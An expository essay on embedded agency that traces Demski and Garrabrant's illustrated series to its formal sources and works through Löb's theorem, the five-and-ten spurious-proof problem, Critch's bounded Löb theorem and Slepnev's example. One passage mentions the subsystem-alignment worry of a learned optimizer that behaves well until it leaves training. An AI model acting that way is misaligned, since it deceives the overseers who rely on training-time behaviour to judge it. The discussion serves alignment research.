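# Informal accounts of embedded agency and the formal results behind them

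## Embedded agency, the texts that explain it, and the logic they rely on

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a program. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, and it can reason about itself and change itself. Most theories of rational choice instead place the agent outside its environment, like a chess player outside the board, and connect the two through a fixed list of moves.

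Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, wrote the best-known introduction to the subject, *Embedded Agency* (2018). It came out as a series of hand-drawn posts. A text version followed in early 2019, and they substantially revised every version in August 2020. Many people know the subject only from the drawings or from forum threads about them. Under the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, one reader wrote that the series was the first time they had felt they understood MIRI's research, and another called it the friendliest explanation of MIRI's agenda yet. The definitions and proofs are in other papers, which are much harder to read. A summary can be right about the general idea and still omit a condition that the proof needs, or suggest something that the proof rules out.

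### Alexei and Emmy

The series opens with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. The game therefore amounts to a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) also makes him clever enough to hold the whole game in his mind, or every game it might be if he does not know which one he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is outside the game and nothing in the game can alter it. He can treat himself as a single unchanging atom.

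In principle, Alexei's choice is simple. He runs each possible input through the function in his head and sends the one that brings the most reward. AIXI, an idealized agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical model of such a player. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more, and AIXI discards any program whose output contradicts what it has observed. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining programs. No program could carry out this calculation, although every environment AIXI considers is computable. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". A dualistic agent is made of different and more powerful stuff than its environment, interacts with it only across a fixed boundary, and has to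 be larger than it.

Emmy is playing real life, so she has no function to feed inputs into. She is inside her environment, and which action she takes is one more fact about it. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to say that this action is better than the ones she will not take. She is also smaller than her world and cannot store an exact model of it, let alone a model of each way it might be. She therefore cannot start where Bayesian reasoning usually does, with a set of possible worlds that includes the true one, and rule out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy can improve herself, but she then needs some assurance that the improved Emmy will still want what she wants. Because she is made of the same material as everything around her, a part of her can also become a problem. While looking for a good plan, she may start a smaller process that is also good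 at planning but has different goals.

Demski and Garrabrant sort these difficulties into four problem areas:

- Decision theory is about how Emmy can compare actions when she will take only one of them; its standard puzzle is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that reasons about its own code takes five dollars although ten are on offer.
- Embedded world-models are models of a world that is larger than the modeller and contains her, and the technical work on them includes logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, and reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that consult the device itself.
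- Robust delegation is about handing one's goals to a more capable successor, who may be one's own future self, and its best-known difficulty is the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what a formal reasoner can prove about its own reliability.
- Subsystem alignment is about keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole.

They warn that these are not four separate problems. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to rearrange, so the problems of delegation and subsystems both arise from her being made of parts. A world much bigger than Emmy may also contain copies of her. She then has too little room in her head to model the world, and also has to work out whether her decision controls only her own action or the action of every copy.

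### Where the proofs are

In the abstract of the text version, Demski and Garrabrant accurately describe it as "an informal survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning" for embedded agents. Over some thirty pages they sketch several arguments, including one from Löb's theorem, but they prove no new theorem. To find out what has been proved, and under which assumptions, readers must consult the works they cite. About twenty-five of the roughly sixty references are blog posts, forum posts or web essays. The rest include Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem and MIRI's own technical reports.

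The main technical reference for the five-and-ten problem is Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a two-page paper that Fallenstein calls a "brief technical note" and places among the quick write-ups from a December 2013 MIRI workshop. Löb's theorem comes from a 1955 paper by Martin Löb in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Patrick LaVictoire wrote a MIRI technical report on the theorem's uses, which he calls an "expository note" and which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015).

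The two main documents on trust in successors are *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, and *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a MIRI technical report by Fallenstein and Nate Soares. MIRI released *Tiling Agents* as an early draft and still lists it as a draft. Logical inductors come from *Logical Induction* (2016), a long preprint by Garrabrant and four colleagues. Reflective oracles have the most conventional publication record. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano published *Reflective Oracles* (2015) as a five-page paper in the proceedings of a logic conference, and Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein followed it with *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The nearest thing to a technical source on subsystem alignment is *Risks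 from Learned Optimization* (2019), a preprint by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

Some of the informal texts are forum threads. The largest is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, in which Yudkowsky announced the tiling draft. LessWrong's wiki entry *Tiling Agents* gives the draft as its reference and lists the forum posts on the subject. It shows 259 comments on the announcement, 18 on Soares's walkthrough of the draft, and 5 on his post about the *Vingean Reflection* report.

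| Informal text | What it explains | Technical source | Kind of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrated series, "Decision Theory" | the five-and-ten problem | Fallenstein | brief technical note |
| Illustrated series, "Decision Theory", and forum threads on Löb's theorem | Löb's theorem | LaVictoire; Löb | expository technical report; journal article |
| Illustrated series, "Embedded World-Models" | probabilities for mathematical sentences | Garrabrant and colleagues | preprint |
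| Illustrated series, "Embedded World-Models" | reflective oracles | Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano; Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein | peer-reviewed conference papers |
| Illustrated series, "Robust Delegation" | trust in a smarter successor | Fallenstein and Soares | technical report |
| The announcement thread and Soares's walkthrough | tiling and the Löbian obstacle | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff | early draft |
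| Illustrated series, "Subsystem Alignment" | optimizers inside optimizers | Hubinger and colleagues | preprint |

The last column doesn't reliably show where the mathematics is. Fallenstein credits the concrete example of an agent that reasons its way into taking the smaller sum to a forum post by Vladimir Slepnev, and the remedies that the note mentions are also in Slepnev's forum posts. A forum post can therefore contain the construction that a technical report explains. The reading lists can also leave out relevant texts. Demski and Garrabrant's bibliography for the illustrated series lists LaVictoire's report and a 2017 forum post by Garrabrant under decision theory, but omits Fallenstein's note. Only the reference list of the text version includes the note as well.

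### What the authors said the work was for

The series ended on 8 November 2018 with a short afterword, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018). It gives the risk from advanced AI as the motive for the research. Most researchers on these puzzles want the people who will build general AI systems to understand those systems, analyze their internal workings and have grounds for confidence in what they will do. But according to the afterword, the series considers the puzzles in their own right, without addressing how solving them would make anyone safer.

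*Embedded Curiosities* then makes two denials that affect how to read everything else. First, nobody should picture future AI systems as written in second-order logic (a formal language in which one can speak about all properties of numbers as well as about the numbers themselves). Second, most of the puzzles do not correspond one by one to ways in which an AI system might fail. The 2018 example was a system that does harm because it is "too Bayesian", while the text version has systems that are "bad at counterfactuals" or "bad at world-modeling". Both versions give these as examples of accidents that are not expected.

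Demski and Garrabrant's actual claim is broader and harder to test. They think that the concepts researchers use to think about agency fit Alexei but not Emmy, and that real AI systems are in Emmy's position. In their view, developers who built powerful systems with only those concepts would be in a bad position, and ordinary work on making systems more capable is unlikely to fix the concepts. They compare research on embedded agency to science, and most other research on AI alignment to engineering. In a reply under *Embedded Agents*, the head of MIRI's agent foundations team drew the same comparison. He wrote that other researchers start with a plan for safe AI, look for flaws and try to fix them, whereas his team builds up understanding until the problem looks easier. He also called the series a "refactoring" of MIRI's older research agenda, with mostly the same problems but one central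 mystery in place of a list of things worth knowing about aligning AI.

The text version contains two more statements of this kind. Demski and Garrabrant write that the five-and-ten problem interests them because an agent can be confused by inferring its own actions even when it knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger pile of money. They are not worried that machines will one day have this trouble. On AIXI, they imagine a programmer who complains to a theorist that nobody could ever run such a model. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also occurs in programs one can run. They agree with the theorist, but add that the feature that makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain. They think this is true of an agent far bigger than its world.

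LaVictoire's introduction, as MIRI quotes it, addresses why so much of the technical work consists of logic when the researchers do not expect machines to think in logic. Löb's theorem shows the simplest form of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. This makes it useful for research on self-modifying agents, both where formal verification is involved (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) and where researchers want clean proofs about model problems. In the model problems, researchers use logic because it lets them prove theorems, and they hope the same phenomenon occurs outside logic. The connection to formal verification is more direct, because a machine that had to verify its successor by formal proof would itself run into Löb's theorem.

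Someone who has met only the puzzles can easily take them for warnings about real AI systems, a reading Demski and Garrabrant deny. They open the text version by asking the reader to suppose that they want to design an AI system for some real-world goal. A few pages later they present the five-and-ten problem, with a program for an agent that only searches for proofs, and then discuss what such an error "makes the AI" do. A reader could fairly take this for a bug report. The titles encourage the same reading, since the tiling draft is about "Self-Modifying AI" and the OPFAI in the name of its forum thread stands for open problems in Friendly AI. In the last part of the series, on subsystem alignment, Demski and Garrabrant do describe something they fear might happen, a learned optimizer that behaves well until it leaves training, and they call powerful misaligned optimizers of this kind a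 real possibility. They present all four areas as one subject, so a reader has little reason to take one part as a warning and another as an illustration. Their fullest denial comes at the very end, which in the drawn version is a separate post.

The words "in most cases" leave room for exceptions, and subsystem alignment looks like one. The series also does not argue that AI safety needs these concepts. Demski and Garrabrant say that the arguments on either side are long and that they have not gone into them. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* says more frankly that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the Löb problem brings anyone closer to building a safe AI. The logic below settles whether theorems about proof-searching agents are true, but not whether they matter for AI.

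### Theories, proofs and the box

A theory, T for short, is a fixed set of axioms in some formal language together with rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The word "axiom" can mislead. In everyday speech an axiom is a truth beyond doubt; for mathematicians, according to the online note *Gödel's Theorem*, axioms are propositions that "it is convenient or amusing to start from". Two will do for a small example. Write S(x) for the number after x. The axioms are

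- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

and the rules are those of ordinary logic, including the right to substitute equals for equals. Peano arithmetic, or PA, has these two axioms, two like them for multiplication, two that say how S behaves (zero comes after no number, and different numbers have different successors), and the principle of induction.

A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2, with 1 written as S(0) and 2 as S(S(0)). The second axiom gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). The first gives S(0) + 0 = S(0). Substituting this into the previous line gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)). A program can check a proof by comparing symbols. It can also go through all possible proofs in order of length, and if a sentence has a proof, the search will eventually reach it. If the sentence has none, the search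 may go on forever.

Much of the later trouble comes from how formal logic treats "if A, then B", written A → B. This statement is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false, whatever B may be. Logicians call an implication with a false A vacuously true. For example, "If 2 + 2 = 5, then the moon is a cheese" is true in this sense. The two halves need no causal link, and the sentence gives no information about what would happen in a world where 2 and 2 made 5.

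Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to code sentences and proofs as whole numbers. Under such a code, "the number m codes a proof of the sentence with code n" becomes a relation between numbers, like "m is divisible by n" but far longer to write out. A theory of arithmetic can therefore express statements about proofs, including its own. For any sentence P, the box notation □P stands for the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of P in T". For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because the code of the short proof above is such a number.

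Two cautions go with the box. There is no limit on the length of the proof: □P is true even if the shortest proof of P would fill a library, while any actual program has to stop searching at some point. And □P is different from the statement that T proves P. The statement is a remark about T, made from outside. □P is a sentence in T's own language, and T may or may not prove it. From here on, T is any theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list. For such theories three links hold between the two levels:

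1. If T proves P, then T proves □P. (Given an actual proof, T can carry out the arithmetic that checks it.)
2. T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). (From proofs of "if P, then Q" and of P, one can assemble a proof of Q.)
3. T proves □P → □□P. (This is the first link again, now proved inside T.)

Missing from the list is the step from □P back to P.

### Consistent and sound

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Under the usual rules of logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent theory proves everything and is useless. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences, where "true" means true of the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every sound theory is consistent, because a contradiction is never true. A consistent theory can still be unsound. For example, we can add the axiom "some number is its own successor" to the two addition axioms. The new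 axiom is false of the whole numbers, so the new theory is unsound. But all three axioms hold if we add to the whole numbers one extra object, ∞, which is its own successor, and let any sum that involves ∞ equal ∞. The theory is therefore consistent, because axioms that all hold in some collection cannot contradict one another.

Informal writing often uses "consistent" and "sound" interchangeably. An agent that reasons in a consistent but unsound theory will never derive a contradiction, but it may still act on falsehoods.

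### Gödel's second theorem and the reflection schema

With the box, T can express its own consistency. Let 0 = 1 stand for a contradiction. Then the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), "there is no proof of 0 = 1", is abbreviated Con(T). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T). PA, for example, does not prove its own consistency.

Gödel constructed a sentence G that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability, G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose T proved G. Whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable, so T would prove □G. By the equivalence it would also prove ¬□G, a contradiction. So if T is consistent, G has no proof in T. This argument is elementary enough to be carried out in T, so T proves Con(T) → ¬□G and therefore Con(T) → G. If T proved Con(T), it would also prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

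Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives a stronger theory that proves PA is consistent, but this theory likewise cannot prove its own consistency. If PA is consistent, then PA plus ¬Con(PA) is also consistent, because PA cannot refute the new axiom. This second theory proves "PA is inconsistent" without ever proving a contradiction. Like the toy theory with ∞, it is consistent but unsound, and it is more instructive because its one false axiom is about proofs.

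A consistent T also cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a single unprovable sentence implies that T is consistent. This argument can be carried out within T, so if T proved that a sentence was unprovable, it would also prove its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do. A program that searches for proofs in T will therefore never find a proof that a sentence is unprovable in T.

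The reflection schema is the collection of all sentences □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), one for each P. Accepting the whole collection means trusting all of T's proofs. T proves the instance □(1 + 1 = 2) → 1 + 1 = 2 because it proves 1 + 1 = 2. But T refutes 2 + 2 = 5, so the instance "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". This step puzzled readers of LaVictoire's notes, and an answer in the forum thread *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* explains it. "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" amounts to the consistency of T, so by Gödel's theorem a consistent T does not prove this instance. If T is sound, then, it cannot prove every instance of the schema, even though all of them are true and most are common sense to anyone who relies on T.

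### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. T can therefore prove exactly those instances of □P → P for which it already proves P.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a good example. A mathematician who trusts PA will agree that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. Agreeing to this leaves the conjecture open. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if PA proves the conjecture itself.

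The theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose that T proves □P → P, and suppose, for contradiction, that T does not prove P.

1. Let T′ be the theory T with ¬P as an extra axiom. T′ is consistent. If a contradiction followed from T and ¬P together, T alone would prove P, by the ordinary method of indirect proof.
2. T′ proves ¬□P. It has □P → P from T and ¬P as an axiom, and from these two ¬□P follows.
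3. T′ proves its own consistency. The reasoning in step 1, "if T does not prove P, then T with ¬P is consistent", is an elementary fact about proofs, and T can establish it. T′ has just proved that T does not prove P, so it can draw the conclusion.
4. T′ is then a consistent theory that proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. So T proves P after all.

Conversely, Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a theory proves its own consistency, it proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, with 0 = 1 for P, it then also proves 0 = 1. The answer in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* derives Gödel's theorem from Löb's in this way.

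A second proof does not use Gödel's second theorem and makes the self-reference explicit. Gödel's method of construction gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → P). In words, L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Since T proves L → (□L → P), by the first two links it also proves □L → (□□L → □P). The third link gives □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □P. By assumption T also proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first link T then proves □L, and from □L and □L → P it proves P. The proof never uses what P is about, so it works equally for a sentence about prime numbers and a sentence about what some program will output.

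"Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin", Löb's paper, answers a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. For such a sentence, T proves H ↔ □H. Gödel's G, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is true and unprovable if T is consistent. It is harder to guess whether H is true, because both answers seem consistent: H is true if it has a proof and false if it has none. Löb's theorem shows that T proves H, because T proves □H → H.

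Demski and Garrabrant state the theorem in symbols as □(□P → P) → □P. This is the same result formalized within T, which proves it for every P. The first box covers the whole implication, so the theorem requires a proof in T of "if P is provable, then P". The truth of that implication is not enough. For example, PA is sound, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true, but PA does not prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

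## The five-and-ten problem as a drawing and as a proof

In the five-and-ten problem, the sentence P to which Löb's theorem applies is about what an agent will do. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money, so it should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its world as two short programs:

```
A():
    for some time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
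        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        with x and y from {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof turns up with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

A is the agent and U is the universe, which pays whatever the agent takes. Each program can refer to the other by quining, a technique that lets a program contain a description of its own code. The agent takes the ten unless it finds a proof that the five is worth more. Of the nine possible pairs (x, y), where x is the payoff for taking the five and y the payoff for taking the ten, only (5, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 5) make the five worth more. Since the ten actually pays more, one would expect the search to find no such proof.

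In their drawn chapter *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski and Garrabrant start from this expectation and argue in a few sentences that, if the search is long enough, "the agent will always choose 5". One reader commented that the gap between Löb's theorem and this conclusion seemed larger than the gaps between the chapter's other points.

### The argument, line by line

Let P be the sentence "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0". This is one of the sentences that favour the five, with x = 5 and y = 0. Let T be the theory in which the agent looks for proofs. The argument is that T, working from the code of both programs, proves each of the following lines:

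1. □P → A = 5. If P has a proof, the agent finds a proof that favours the five, and its code then returns 5.
2. A = 5 → U = 5. This is in the universe's code.
3. A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0). A program returns only one value. If A = 5, then "A = 10" is false, and an implication with a false first half is true.
4. A = 5 → P. Lines 2 and 3 supply the two halves of P.
5. □P → P. This follows from lines 1 and 4.
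6. P. This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

Since T proves P, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof spurious, though it contains no mistake and P is true. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of P is vacuously true and gives no information about what taking the ten would have paid.

T also proves the honest sentence "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 10", which follows from the universe's code in a step or two. This sentence is consistent with P, and together they imply that if A = 10, then U is both 0 and 10, so A is not 10, which is correct. The agent will probably find the honest proof long before the spurious one, but this doesn't help, because the agent's code checks only for proofs with x > y.

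*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post, reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". This is correct, at least if we ignore the lengths of proofs. The first half of P is always true, and in this universe the second half is true only if the agent does not take the ten. For an agent that always takes one bill or the other, P is therefore equivalent to "A = 5", and the agent takes the five if and only if T proves that it does. This makes "A = 5" equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence H, so T proves it.

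Lines 2 to 4 are sound, but Demski and Garrabrant's explanation of line 3 contains a slip. They write that a false proposition such as "the agent outputs 10" implies everything, including that the universe outputs 5. TurnTrout, a commenter on the drawn chapter, pointed out that the last number should be 0. "Everything" does include 5, so the sentence is true, but it leaves out the case the proof uses, which could confuse readers new to vacuous truth.

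Löb's theorem applies only if T proves line 5. T proves it because the agent makes P true by acting on a proof of P. The argument therefore depends on line 1, the only line that connects a proof to an action.

### A search that has to stop

The box in line 1 allows a proof of any length, but the agent searches only for "some time". If the shortest proof of P is too long for the agent to find in that time, □P is true but the agent takes the ten, so line 1 is false. Demski and Garrabrant's version of the argument omits this point.

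Letting the agent search without a limit repairs the line but makes the problem trivial. An ordinary program with an unlimited search never reaches "else: return 10". T can prove this from the code, so T proves that A is not 10, and P follows without Löb's theorem. The agent takes the five only because it cannot take the ten. Löb's theorem is needed only if the agent would take the ten when there is no proof. An agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops, could check whether the unlimited search would succeed and take the ten if it would not. Line 1 would then be exactly right, but no real program can have such a device.

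For real programs, the missing step comes from Andrew Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Critch, then at MIRI, counts the length of a proof in characters. Take a formula p(k) about a number k and a computable function f. Suppose T proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's theorem is that there is then a threshold k̂ such that T proves p(k) for every k above k̂. It has three conditions:

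- T can represent every computable function, can write the number k in roughly log k symbols (as binary notation does), and allows abbreviations in proofs.
- T proves the hypothesis as a single statement about all k. A separate proof for each k is not enough.
- f(k) grows faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c. Here E measures how much longer proofs become when T reasons about them. If a sentence has a proof of n characters, T needs at most E(n) characters to prove that it has one.

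Critch estimates that in a practical proof system E would grow only in proportion to n.

He applies the theorem to a different puzzle, but it also fits the five-and-ten agent. Let A_k be the agent that checks every proof of up to k characters, let U_k be its universe, and let p(k) be the sentence P about these two programs. T proves from the code that, for all k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then A_k = 5. Lines 2 to 4 then give p(k). The hypothesis therefore holds with f(k) = k, which grows faster than E(c · log k) if E is linear, or even polynomial. So T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

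The agent still has to find a proof of p(k) within its limit. The proof that covers all k above the threshold has a fixed length of N characters. Critch shows that adapting it to a particular k brings the total to about 2N + log k characters, plus a constant. If N were 50,000, for example, an agent with a limit of 1,000,000 characters would need about 100,000 characters for the proof and about 20 more to write k in binary. That is well within its limit, so it finds the proof and takes the five.

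With this repair, the claim in the illustrated series is correct, and "enough" search means a length limit above some threshold, whose value the theorem doesn't give. The weakest reasoners, whose limit is too low for any proof, get the best result because they take the ten. Agents may be unable to reach the threshold in practice, because the time needed to try every string of up to k characters grows exponentially with k.

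A puzzle from Critch shows how unreliable intuition is here. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If the limit is high enough, two copies of FairBot both find the proof and cooperate, so the mechanism that costs the five-and-ten agent five dollars produces the better outcome in this case. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, all of them either expected each copy to wait for the other until both searches ran out and both defected, or gave an invalid reason for cooperation. Critch also got it wrong at first.

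### Two agents that are easy to confuse

The agent above acts on a proof that favours the five but ignores a proof that favours the ten. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by building in this asymmetry, and then describe a second agent. This one looks for any proof that gives a value for both actions, and takes the action with the higher value in the first such proof it finds. Its choice therefore depends on the order in which it searches.

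Two commenters on the drawn chapter, Jozdien and Eigil Rischel, asked why the argument doesn't work equally well for the ten. Let R be the mirror image of P, "if A = 5, then U = 0, and if A = 10, then U = 10". If A = 10, then R is true, so if T could prove that □R implies A = 10, R would follow by Löb's theorem. Rischel at first suspected that the system had to be inconsistent. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, replied that no agent's code can make both arguments work, and Rischel then found the step that fails. The first agent takes the ten only if it finds no proof that favours the five. If T proved both R and P, it would be inconsistent, but T cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its own consistency. The argument for the five does not depend on T's consistency, because the agent takes the five if it finds one proof that favours it, whatever else T proves.

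Demski gave Jozdien the same answer in terms of the program. The asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code, and if the code were reversed, the Löbian argument would make the agent take the ten. He added that a less obvious asymmetry could lie in the order of a proof search. People who build theorem provers usually think of the proofs as a fixed collection to search, and do not ask whether the search order affects which theorems are true.

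In the plain universe, the second agent tries short proofs first, so it soon finds the honest proof and takes the ten. P is then false, because A = 10 and U = 10. Following the two programs step by step gives a proof in T that P is false, so if T is consistent, it has no proof of P of any length. For the first agent, in the same universe and with a long enough search, the spurious proof of P does exist.

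In the forum thread *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a reader wrote out a similar argument in six lines and asked how the agent would prove line 1, "if P is provable, then I take the five". The reader considered two interpretations. On the first, the agent stops as soon as it finds a proof that one action is better than the other. A proof that favours the ten might then come earlier in the search, and the agent cannot prove that none does. On the second, the agent looks only for a proof of P. Line 1 then holds, but the reader doubted that the result was interesting, because the agent is programmed to look for a proof of one arbitrary sentence and can only return 5 or run forever.

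The worry about earlier proofs does not apply to the first agent, which passes over any proof that favours the ten and returns 5 whichever proof favouring the five it finds first. It is not quite the agent of the second interpretation either, because it accepts any of three sentences and takes the ten when its time runs out. The worry is justified for the second agent, because if that agent first finds a proof that favours the ten, it takes the ten even though P may be provable. T therefore cannot derive line 1 from the code.

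The reader thought the argument confuses "P is provable in T" with "the agent finds a proof of P in its particular search". The informal version does have this gap, which Critch's theorem closes for the first agent but not for the second. The thread did not get that far. The first reply treated the problem as a general question about how an agent reasons in a world where it takes the five, and the reader answered that this was not the topic.

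The complaint that the first agent is rigged is harder to dismiss. Ian Televan made a similar objection in the comments on the drawn chapter, arguing that the program as written does not maximize anything, so taking the five is not a failure to maximize. Demski agreed that the code does not compute a maximum, but replied that it is supposed to do well and doesn't, and that a programmer who had never heard of spurious proofs might write it by accident. He added that "something like this was seriously proposed at some point".

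### Slepnev's separate proof searcher

The first concrete example is in Vladimir Slepnev's forum post of 25 March 2012, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (posted as cousin_it). UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Slepnev (2012) splits the agent into two programs. One of them, A, takes a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, A takes that action. Otherwise A works out the problem itself. Action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields 10.

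His first attempt failed because the proof had to be about what A does when given that very proof, and no proof can contain a full copy of itself. Slepnev therefore added a program Q that produces the proof, so that the proof can refer to "A's action on Q's output" without quoting the output. Let X be the sentence "if A's action on Q's output is 1, then U = 5, and if it is not 1, then U ≤ 5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. Suppose that X is provable. Then Q finds a proof, A checks it and takes action 1, and U is 5. This makes the first half of X true, and the second half is vacuously true. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore returns a proof of X, and A takes the 5.

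The example avoids both difficulties with line 1. Q has no time limit, so if a proof exists, Q finds it. Q also looks for a proof of only one sentence, so it can't find a proof of a different one first. But the example gets this certainty by leaving A no real choice. Q returns nothing except a proof of X, so A's own problem-solving never comes into play. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, pointed out that Q is dangerous because it skips the natural arguments and accepts only a spurious one, and because the agent acts on whatever Q finds.

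One commenter asked whether the example means that the proof system proves false statements and is therefore unsound, but withdrew the comment after noticing that taking action 1 makes the second half of X true whatever U would otherwise have been. X is indeed true. Slepnev concluded that an agent of this kind cannot safely use just any searcher that returns valid arguments, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

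Nobody would build Q on purpose, but Slepnev worried that a programmer might end up with a bad searcher by accident. Suppose the universe runs a long, complicated computation before it pays out the 10. The honest proof that the 10 is better has to follow this computation to its end, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof shows that the agent takes the 5 and can ignore the other branch of the universe's code, so it stays about the same length. With invented lengths, in characters, the comparison might look like this:

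| What the universe does if the agent does not take the 5 | Honest proof of the better action | Spurious proof for the 5 | Action if the shorter proof decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays 10 at once | 400 | 3,000 | takes the 10 |
| runs a slow computation, then pays 10 | 900,000 | 3,000 | takes the 5 |
| runs a slow computation, then pays 0 | 900,000 | 3,000 | takes the 5 |

The last row is what Slepnev calls a "further plot twist". If the slow branch pays 0, the 5 is the better choice and the agent takes it, but it does so because of the spurious proof, which would have worked just as well if the slow branch had paid 10 or 1,000. The agent's correct choice therefore gives no sign that its reasoning is flawed.

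The lengths of spurious proofs in the table are for Slepnev's set-up, where Q ignores honest proofs. They suggest but do not prove what might happen to the second agent, which searches in order of length and acts on the first proof about both actions. As the plain universe showed, whether such an agent has a spurious proof depends on what its search finds first. In the second row, applying Löb's theorem would require a proof in T that if P has a short proof, then the agent takes the 5. T would have to rule out an even shorter proof that favours the 10. It could do this by checking every shorter string of characters, but the resulting proof would be far longer than the honest proof, when it needs to be shorter.

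Commenters on the 2012 post ran into the same difficulty. Orthonormal asked whether somebody could design a universe in which an agent that searches for proofs in order of length is certain to find a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev answered that he did not know. A reader called gRR then proposed a series of universes. Slepnev objected to the first that "if S is provable, then S" was not apparent from the code, because the agent could find a different proof earlier. Slepnev, who devised the example, was making the same objection as the reader of the five-and-ten thread. A later attempt by gRR used a theory stronger than the agent's own, and Slepnev gave a counterexample to one of its steps.

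Demski and Garrabrant write that if the universe is harder to predict but pays the same, the shortest proof "will short-circuit the complicated universe and be spurious", but they do not prove this. Slepnev had written only that one "may" end up with a spurious proof, which fits the argument better. The formal work supports the claim that the first agent takes the five. The same claim about the second agent in a slow universe is plausible, but the arguments given so far do not establish it.

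Q also takes exponential time, even if the proof it needs is fairly short, because it goes through all proofs in order. Slepnev asked whether a program could instead construct the self-referential proof directly, following the steps in the proof of Löb's theorem. He had tried and failed, and gRR replied with only a sketch.

### Where the problem comes from, and what Fallenstein's note adds

The problem has no single first statement. Fallenstein's December 2013 note uses the name "5-and-10 problem" and, for that name, links to a comment under Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a forum post about a different decision theory. The kind of agent that has this problem comes from Slepnev's August 2010 post, "What a reduction of 'could' could look like". For each action, the agent tries to prove a sentence of the form "if I take this action, then U equals this number",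 and it takes the action with the highest number. Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Slepnev wrote his 2012 example after Nesov and orthonormal asked for a formal version.

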